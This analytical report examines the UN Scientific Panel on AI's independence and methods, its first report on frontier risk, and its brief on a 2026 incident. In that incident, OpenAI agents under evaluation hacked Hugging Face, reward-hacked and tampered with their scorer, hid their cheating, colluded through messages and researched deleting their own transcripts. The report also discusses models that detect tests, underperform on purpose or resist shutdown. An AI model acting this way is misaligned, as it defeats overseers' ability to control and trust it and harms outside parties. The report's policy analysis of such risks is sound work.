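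In June 2026 the European Union asked the Co-Chairs how they handled conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also thought safeguards should keep those employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations. According to an automatic transcript by UN Transcripts, Ressa listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that if a member is worried about undue influence, the members discuss it openly among themselves. These precautions are sensible, but nobody outside the Panel can check how well they work.

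Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden pressed this point a week after the first report came out, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They found that the report doesn't give the amounts of its donations, any conditions attached to them, or the split between money and help in kind. They also found no declarations of interest by individual members. They say this is not evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

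Tucker and colleagues compare how three other organisations handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Confidentiality alone is therefore not unusual, but the UN Panel's process is weak because it has neither published the declarations nor described any independent committee that examines them.

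On 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. These links do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel's first report is not flattering to AI companies. But a newspaper had to reveal the links, and published declarations and full details of donations would have let readers judge them from the start.

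Three of the four donors to the first report were governments of rich countries. The fourth was the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money Tucker and colleagues trace to the technology sector. They find it awkward that a Panel with these backers warns about AI power being concentrated in a few advanced economies and firms. They recommend that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can match one government's money to one piece of work.

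They also want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Staff from Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies handle the secretariat's logistics, fundraising and communications, and nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN official reviews or approves the findings. The Office is still powerful for a supporting body, because it helped review the candidates, raises the money, organises the work and has its own policy agenda on AI.

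### The climate panel's way of working

Governments have far more control over the IPCC. They set its procedures, help define its questions, review its drafts, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence and draft the reports.

The AI Panel has no such stage. Its members chose the seven themes of their working groups, wrote the report and released it. Governments could comment at the June briefing but had not yet seen the text. No single member could block the report. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel had agreed on a final sign-off, at which any member could refuse support and have the disagreement stated at the end. No member did so in 2026.

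The Panel works much faster than comparable bodies. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after more than 60 virtual meetings and the three days in Madrid. The equivalent body for biodiversity, which is faster than the IPCC, needs three years for an assessment. An AI assessment begun in March 2026 on that schedule would appear in 2029, after the Panel's current members have left office.

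The AI Panel can also be more candid than the climate panel. If its scientists write that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, it can publish that sentence unchanged. Under the climate panel's rules, a government whose companies sell such systems could hold up the sentence in the summary until the scientists weakened it. The AI Panel's own members still have to agree, which also weakens the wording, though less. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must reach consensus "build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

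The Panel loses government commitment to its findings, because ministers receive its report without having agreed to any of it. They can dismiss it as the opinion of outsiders more easily than a summary their own officials have accepted sentence by sentence. If the report finds that a certain capability is dangerous, governments may have to argue over that finding again before they can negotiate about it.

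For frontier risk, the trade-off still looks right in the short run. The United States opposed the Panel's existence, so requiring American approval for every line could easily have produced a bland summary or none at all. The drawback will come later, if the Panel's findings are to support an agreement that the United States and China have to carry out.

Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in a June 2026 article that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can undermine the other. Governments accept a panel that responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, but its scientists are believable only if they can report evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, while complete isolation makes it useless to policymakers. The IPCC manages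 this conflict with separate layers for governments and experts, although climate politics has made its approval sessions increasingly difficult.

During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting the separate committee of advisers in the zero draft review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance independence with legitimacy. The committee could then have recorded objections without changing the findings. The negotiators dropped the committee, which left no one to fill this role.

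Oweke does not call for restoring that layer. He thinks the Panel can still earn legitimacy if it is open about its procedures, visibly makes its own decisions and represents diverse perspectives. To be scientifically credible, it needs rigorous ways of selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. That is harder when members meet mostly online and most do not know UN politics.

### The objection that the Panel's methods are opaque

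Diplomats asked for published procedures before the Panel first met. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) summarises a meeting in New York on 5 February 2026 at which participants called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making authority. They also wanted the scientists to make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them. A week later, just after the vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

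The Co-Chairs have since explained a good deal, mostly orally. Bengio said in June that members ranked the working groups they wanted to join and could read the drafts and attend the meetings of all the others. Volunteers kept each group on schedule but had no extra say. A small editorial group, with at least one person from each working group, met weekly and made urgent decisions, and any member could attend. Ressa added that members could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a formulation, and that such dissent "stays visible".

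Disagreement among the members is hard to find in the report. They present a "broad consensus" and state in a disclaimer that nobody is expected to endorse every point, but they do not say who disagreed about what. A reader therefore cannot tell whether 39 members or 25 were convinced by a given warning about loss of control. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has smoothed over its differences, even though it is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus.

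They also complain that the Panel relies heavily on material from AI developers and people close to them when it describes what the systems can do, even though it warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The Panel has little choice, since it cannot test models itself, but it could tell readers which findings depend on a company's own claims and how much it discounted them.

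Tucker and colleagues' most important criticism for frontier risk concerns the report's priorities. They cannot see why it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and says much less about the harms of existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without a published method, nobody can tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or the influence of a famous Co-Chair. A government that wanted to ignore a warning about loss of control could use the same argument in bad faith.

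The resolution gives governments no right to approve the Panel's reports, and Bengio told the Assembly that the members had picked the themes together. Tucker and colleagues therefore go too far in finding it unclear whether governments filter the Panel's findings or whether the Panel sets its own agenda.

Ressa gave the most direct reply, three weeks before their article appeared. She mentioned Oweke, who was in the room, and accepted his question of whether science can stay independent of politics and industry as the central one for the Panel. She said that the members felt pulled by governments and by a field that depends heavily on industry funding, and that they had "held the line". Later in the session she distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she thought healthy, from interference. Her assurance was sincere, but Oweke had asked for procedures that outsiders could inspect.

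The United Kingdom asked at the same briefing whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. Neither Co-Chair answered either question before the meeting closed. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UK Government's page for that report includes its principles and procedures, which could serve as a model. He told the Assembly that the Panel would refine its processes, and perhaps set up a way to consult outside experts, as it worked towards its first full annual report in 2027.

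## What the Panel's first report says about frontier risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the UN's page for the report, its central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards against them. This is largely a warning about frontier risk, although the Panel could have focused on schools and jobs instead. The full text is less focused than the warning, and its evidence is uneven.

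### A month and a half of writing

Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half and that its figures run to May 2026, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The haste shows in places, such as a statistic about new kinds of jobs that starts from 1945 in the summary and from 1940 in the body.

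The report's disclaimer defines "broad consensus" as "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous", so any member may still reject a given sentence.

The Panel also does not rate its confidence in its findings. The UN's climate panel labels individual statements with terms such as "high confidence", so readers can tell a settled result from a tentative one. The AI report can present a measured trend, a laboratory result and a worry about the future one after another in the same tone, and readers have to check the references to tell them apart.

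The Co-Chairs describe the risk more bluntly in UN News' *‘The science is here’* than in the report they signed. Yoshua Bengio says that science cannot rule out a catastrophe, whether AI acts alone or is used by malicious people, and Ressa says the risks to the human species are already "too high". In the report, the 40 members agreed only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

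### Longer tasks and stronger attacks

The best-known trend in the report is the growing length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times human experts on these tasks and finds the task length at which an agent fails half the time. In the summary, the Panel says this length doubles every four to seven months. A chart in the body shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. An agent that can handle a four-hour task would take about 22 months to reach a 40-hour task, a full working week, at the slower pace and about 15 months at the faster one.

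The Panel expected that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the lower end of that forecast has come true.

Longer tasks matter for loss of control because an agent that works alone for a day takes many steps that nobody watches. They also matter for how fast AI improves. The Panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours, though they succeed less often on eight-hour tasks, and that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. It considers the research results a lower bound because models have improved since then. If AI speeds up AI development, people will have less time to check whether each new system is safe. Bengio told reporters that some people inside the companies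 think AI could match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years, but said he was agnostic.

The exam scores in the report have become outdated faster than the rest of it. The best models answered about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 88% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the top score had been 19% in January 2025. By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems that no mathematician had solved, an ability that tests with known answers can't measure.

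The Panel's strongest evidence on misuse is about AI models' ability to find security flaws, which hackers could use to break into systems. The Panel describes how Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advanced models helped raise the number of security fixes from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The Mozilla figure is more convincing because it comes from the people who had to fix the flaws, not from the company that built the model.

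Frontier models also reproduced 83.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, compared with 22.6% for systems a year earlier. This figure is also becoming outdated. In December 2026 a news tracker, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, listed a report that OpenAI's models had cracked a test reputed to be the hardest in British cybersecurity.

### Models that recognise a test

The Panel gives several reasons why testing models for dangerous abilities before release currently proves little. The simplest is that developers run most of the tests. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. Without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, the Panel writes, safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". Some companies have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but they do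 so without outside checks.

The models cause a second problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a tester asks a model for help making a nerve agent. If the model recognises the test, it might refuse, then later help a customer who makes the same request. The Panel relies on Needham and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models often detect when they are being evaluated, and on van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that models can underperform on purpose. From these results, the Panel warns that a model could hide a dangerous ability, either on a person's orders or on its own.

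This worry is well founded, but the Panel cites no case in which a model hid such an ability from testers before a real release, though testers might not know if one had. OpenAI has since found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the December news listed by AIAIAI.FYI, which adds support to the Panel's concern.

The Panel discusses two ways to examine more than a model's behaviour. Testers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which helps only if the written steps match what the model is doing. They can also train a second program to read the model's internal activity and predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model, so this method also depends on goodwill.

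### How strong the evidence on loss of control is

The Panel's boldest finding is in the summary: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The Panel adds that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, that cases of disobedience are accumulating, and that, to avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions.

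The Panel cites thin evidence for these sentences. It supports its statement about models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown with a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues. It supports its statement about the lack of reliable methods of control with *Corrigibility* by Soares and colleagues, a theoretical paper from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. The main paragraph on loss of control is about 80 words long and has no citations. The Panel never describes a shutdown experiment, including which model the researchers used, what they told it, or how often it disobeyed.

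Those details would change how a government interprets the finding. Researchers often design such experiments to provoke disobedience, for instance by giving a model a goal it cannot reach if somebody switches it off. Such a result shows that disobedience is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in an office or a power station. The Panel may well be right about control, and many researchers would agree, but an adviser who wanted to check the claim before briefing a minister would have to search for the evidence from scratch.

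The report is more useful on the gaps in oversight. Many governments want a "human in the loop", a person who can step in when an AI system goes wrong. The Panel points out that nobody has turned this into a measurable requirement, such as how quickly the person must be able to intervene or which actions must be reversible. Having a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome, so the Panel would put people where a task is uncertain, involves ethical judgement or is hard to check automatically. It also warns that tests of a single agent miss what several agents may do together, such as collude.

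### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to regulate well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a separate assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses the same term. According to that report, a government that acts too early can entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm.

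Biological weapons are the clearest example of the danger in waiting for conclusive evidence, because that evidence might be an outbreak. The Panel finds that AI is steadily lowering the expertise people need to make and use engineered pathogens, but concedes that the true extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The labour market is a milder case. Bengio told reporters that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, during which the technology changes.

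At the launch, Bengio suggested that governments should, in the meantime, choose policies that hold up whether AI progress stalls next month or continues at an exponential pace, since nobody knows which will happen. That favours measures such as independent testing and incident reporting, which waste little if progress stalls and matter a great deal if it continues. It gives less support to a ban, whose drawbacks depend heavily on how AI progresses. The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It hopes for better ways of looking inside models, tests in realistic, changing environments, and monitoring after release, including databases of AI incidents.

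The Panel names seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and economic growth
- jobs
- the use of AI by non-state actors to make chemical and biological weapons
- the environment
- the global AI supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and societies

Loss of control is missing from the list. The Panel offers the items only as examples, but the omission is odd because few subjects in the report combine such high stakes with so little direct evidence.

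### A fifth of the pages

By a rough count, frontier risk takes up seven of the 36 pages between the report's summary and references. The count includes the passages on testing, agents, hacking and the control of openly released models, but not general material on how capable AI has become. None of the report's seven domains is about frontier risk alone. The closest, "Security, systems and environmental implications", covers loss of control along with water use and electronic waste. Two of the eight general findings before the domains are mainly about frontier risk.

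The report devotes about eight pages to harms that AI systems already cause, such as deepfakes, discrimination, child sexual abuse and chatbots that encourage suicide. Researchers at Umeå University objected that the Panel stresses catastrophic risk and says much less about existing harms. They are right about the summary and the publicity, but not about the body of the report.

The page count partly supports the charge of dilution, and the Panel's plans support it more strongly. The Panel's proposed subjects for thematic briefs included the environment, child safety, governance instruments and the use of AI in space, courts and financial markets. The Panel did not mention loss of control or biological weapons, although it left the list open and issued a brief on an AI incident in September 2026.

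The Panel's broad membership also helped it identify a frontier risk that a panel drawn only from the countries that build frontier models could easily have missed. The Panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard that blocks a would-be poisoner's request in English might fail if he asks in Tigrinya, which millions of people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak.

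### The narrower report from Bletchley

The *International AI Safety Report* covers many of the same topics in far more depth. Bengio recalls in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the climate panel inspired the report's design. He delivered an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

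| | The Panel's first report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution | Bletchley summit |
| Subject | All civilian AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Writers | 40 Panel members | More than 30 writers under Bengio |
| Role of governments | The Assembly appointed the members | Advisers nominated by governments reviewed a draft |
| Secretariat | UN bodies | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute |
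| Pages before the references | 46 | 156 |
| Main passage on loss of control | About 80 words | Eight pages |
| Between editions | Thematic briefs | "Key Updates" |

The eight pages supply much of what the Panel left out, starting with how a model comes to pursue the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers thought they were teaching it to collect coins, but it had learned to reach a location. Bengio and colleagues also say that how bad a failure could get is affected by how critical the systems around an agent are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can rent cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

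Bengio and colleagues are also less concerned about current systems. They define loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to pose that risk, though these systems are improving in relevant areas. The Panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but never says whether any existing system could permanently escape control. The Panel published five months later, and Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, so the Panel may have had grounds for more concern, but it does not explain the difference.

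AI changes faster than either yearly report can follow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the Safety Report, give this as their reason for issuing Key Updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Panel's thematic briefs serve the same purpose over a much wider range of subjects.

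The two reports are not independent, so a government that finds the same warning in both has mostly seen the same evidence twice. Bengio leads both. Three other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran, advised on the Safety Report, as did Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points on frontier risk, including the dependence on developer goodwill and the evidence dilemma.

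The Panel adds political standing, because the General Assembly voted to appoint its members and its report goes to all 193 member states. More than 30 countries and organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but the United States, which had backed the previous edition, did not. The Panel's report adds little to the science of frontier risk, and a minister with time to read only one of the two on that subject should read the Safety Report.

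Changes to the Safety Report are the most telling evidence on the charge of dilution. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on frontier risks, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. The creation of a broad body thus helped the Safety Report to specialise. But depth did not bring influence, at least in New Delhi, where governments met two weeks after the 2026 edition came out and endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

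### Does the report hide the people who build AI?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or design. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the second in its AI Act. Salvaggio fears that policymakers will copy the Panel's omission. He blames it partly on Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he regards as free advertising for the industry. He thinks this concern draws attention to what a system can do and away from the people who made it that way.

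He is right about the definition, although the OECD had removed humans from it three years earlier. Some of the Panel's other wording also supports his point. The members write that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, as if the chatbots had planned this themselves, when it results from how companies train and reward them. The members also do not mention developers in the paragraph on loss of control.

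But Salvaggio goes too far when he says that much of the rest of the report obscures human responsibility. The Panel complains that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and wants legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Salvaggio even quotes approvingly the Panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

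People can also worry about existential risk without forgetting the developers. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues explains misaligned goals as a product of training, for instance when a developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for what it wants. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that technology "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change. A warning can also be true even if it gives developers free advertising. Salvaggio's complaint does justify a small correction. The Panel could put designers and their objectives back into the definition in its next annual report, due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

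### A standing place to talk

Near the end of its last domain, the Panel lists the places where frontier developers, governments and scientists already meet, from the AI summits and a Shanghai conference to standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It finds each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A UN platform could host discussions continuously and for every country, complementing the others.

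The Panel gives the proposal two bullet points and leaves it out of the summary. It does not say who would run the platform, what would be on the agenda, or why a company would come. Nor does it explain how the platform would relate to the Dialogue, which meets for two days a year and so can hardly be continuous. The promise to include everyone may also conflict with the platform's purpose. A developer that had just found a way around its own safeguards might tell a few governments in confidence, but explaining the method to all 193 would be reckless.

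At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, and Ressa said that prescribing policy was up to the states in Geneva. Some governments soon wanted more than discussion, and in September 2026 twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for a watchdog with the power to verify compliance, Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*.

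## How the Panel responded to an AI incident in 2026

Ten days after the Panel published its first report, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, exchanged messages even though OpenAI meant them to work separately, and tried to hide that they were cheating on the evaluation. No human directed the individual steps.

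On 21 September 2026, the Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident. The General Assembly had neither required the Panel to warn of new dangers nor authorized it to question developers. The brief is therefore a good test of how fast the Panel can react between annual reports and whether it can judge a leading AI company independently.

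### Sixty-two days

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its infrastructure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, and gave a fuller account on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day, an outside investigation for METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

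The fastest international response was *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a 25 July entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, written by an AI system, classifies the event as an incident because the harm occurred. It mentions that the FBI became involved but explains little about the causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
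|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 0 |
| 25 July | Entry in the OECD's monitor | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI's fuller account and METR's investigation | 36 |
| 21 September | The Panel's brief | 62 |
| 30 September | US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents | 71 |

The Panel published its brief in 62 days, which was quick for a UN body. That is too slow to help anyone stop an attack, but a scientific panel isn't expected to do that. The Panel had no detailed account to assess until OpenAI and METR supplied one, 26 days before the brief came out. The evaluation runs that led to the attack began on 7 July, a day after the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, so the Panel's next annual report was about ten months away.

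The UN calendar probably influenced the date as well. The Panel released an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it when they met in New York for the General Assembly's High-level Week. Some of the material shows signs of haste. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), includes the same sentence twice in a quotation from one of the members. The Panel promises to post updated versions and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what it corrects.

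### Whose evidence the Panel used

The Panel may only review existing research, so it could not inspect OpenAI's systems or read the agents' logs. It drew on disclosures by the two companies involved, METR's investigation and wider research on how AI agents go wrong. METR's work is the main check on what the companies said.

METR's investigators had better access than outsiders usually get. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free in its experiments. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

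OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The brief covers much more, from May to July, including the events inside OpenAI. Its best-known figures, about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, match METR's. The Panel had no comparable outside investigation of most of what happened before July or of the damage to OpenAI's own systems, so it had to rely largely on the company. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion into its servers but had no way of knowing how OpenAI had trained the agents.

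A developer's early accounts can leave a lot out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that many other cases involving OpenAI's agents surfaced in the first two weeks of September. In one, agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. These details came out after OpenAI's fuller account and days before the Panel published.

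METR does not regard its own work as a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a full investigation would have to establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on the copy of METR's report on LessWrong, a discussion forum, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

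Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed reported the donor ties that cast doubt on the Panel's independence from AI companies. The brief shows no clear sign that those ties softened the Panel's treatment of OpenAI. In it, the Panel told world leaders that the company's agents had cheated, concealed it and attacked another firm.

### Three conditions for loss of control

Yoshua Bengio summed up the argument in the press release, saying that researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". He said all three had come together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

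A goal is misaligned when it conflicts with what people intended. OpenAI wanted the agents to complete cybersecurity exercises, but many worked on deceiving the program that scored the exercises. The Panel explains how training can produce such behaviour through reward hacking and reward tampering. Suppose a school pays a pupil for every answer that a marking machine accepts. She is reward hacking if she learns to write nonsense that the machine accepts, and reward tampering if she gets into the machine and changes her marks.

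METR found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of work of this kind. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the scorer worked. They were capable enough to break into a real company, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The environment allowed the attack because the barriers around the test failed and, according to the OECD's monitor, OpenAI did not notice the breach for days.

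The list is useful because a developer can act on any of the three items, by changing how it trains agents, withholding some capabilities, or tightening the environment. Tightening the environment is the quickest, and it might well have prevented this attack. The Panel worries that it will work less well over time, since a future agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them. This is what the Panel means when it writes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", though that is a strong claim to base largely on one incident.

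A government can't judge how serious a case is from the conditions alone. All three were present in July, and people still stopped the agents. OpenAI arguably lost control for a few days under the Panel's definition, since it could not stop an attack it had not noticed, but it never lost control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which applies only when there is no clear way to regain control. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades warning signs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. A minister would find a scale like that easier to act on than a list of conditions.

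The Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Some experts consider human extinction plausible and others dismiss it, and the Panel finds no reliable estimate of its likelihood. The Panel does not treat this uncertainty as reassurance, and it says that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones.

The incident is still much better evidence than the Panel had in its first report, where the main passage on loss of control had no citations. But it is one episode at one company, and the agents did not all behave alike. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the shared message board took part in the attack. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong comments, at least one declined after writing that another agent's uploads looked malicious.

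Bengio went further, saying that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". He may be right, and he noted that researchers had seen misaligned goals elsewhere. But METR could not examine the earlier training incidents, so no outsider has traced these agents' behaviour to its cause. On this point the Panel relies on research about other systems and on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

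### Lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Because the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, it reviewed what other high-risk fields do and offered the results as options. On its web page, the Panel lists aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, the Panel member who specialises in AI engineering, named aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and listed the practices of incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.

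The Panel argues for incident reporting because no single organisation or country sees enough failures to recognise every pattern. This summer, for example, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Each developer knew its own case best, and the companies under attack knew even less. The Panel adds that failures can cross borders, which is also the argument for states to notify each other.

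With independent scrutiny, investigators would no longer need an invitation. Layered safeguards, or defence in depth, use several barriers in a row so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. The Panel recommends neither outright, but it states that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, which is the usual reason for having more than one layer.

Lu warned that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. METR's findings suggest one reason. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts. A reporting system for AI incidents would therefore need records that the agents cannot access. Few other industries have had to consider this problem. Aviation investigators, for example, depend on flight recorders but do not have to guard against tampering by the engine.

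As in the first report, the Panel came close to giving advice rather than just presenting options. Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News presented this as a demand in a story that also appears on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Governments that object to a prescriptive Panel could complain about the headline, but they would find little wrong with the measures, most of which other industries adopted long ago.

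### The charge that the Panel excused OpenAI

The sharpest criticism came from three of the Umeå University researchers who had questioned the Panel's independence in July. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the Panel of presenting a company's misconduct as a technical mystery, and ask why it chose this case. They see familiar failures of security, oversight and conduct at OpenAI that happened to involve an AI agent. They argue that the Panel shifts blame from the people who built the system to the system itself by calling the incident a new class of risk.

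The Panel does address the ordinary failure, contrary to what its critics claim. Its press release describes the "immediate lesson" as being that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". In a passage the critics quote, the Panel writes that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel's July definition of AI did not make this point as directly, and Salvaggio complained that month that it left out the people who design the systems.

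But the sentence about cybersecurity does not name anyone who overlooked anything. The critics object to similar wording in the brief, such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which names the software that failed but no company. They have a point, because the Panel could easily have named OpenAI as the party responsible for securing its own tests, and it could still do so in the next version.

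The objection to the Panel's human-like language is also fair. The Panel explains early on that it uses words such as "cheat" and "try" as shorthand and does not mean that agents have minds. But elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to help the group. METR had described this more soberly, saying that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task. UN News later reported that agents opted to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes the same objection to the word "rogue", arguing that it suits headlines but hinders understanding.

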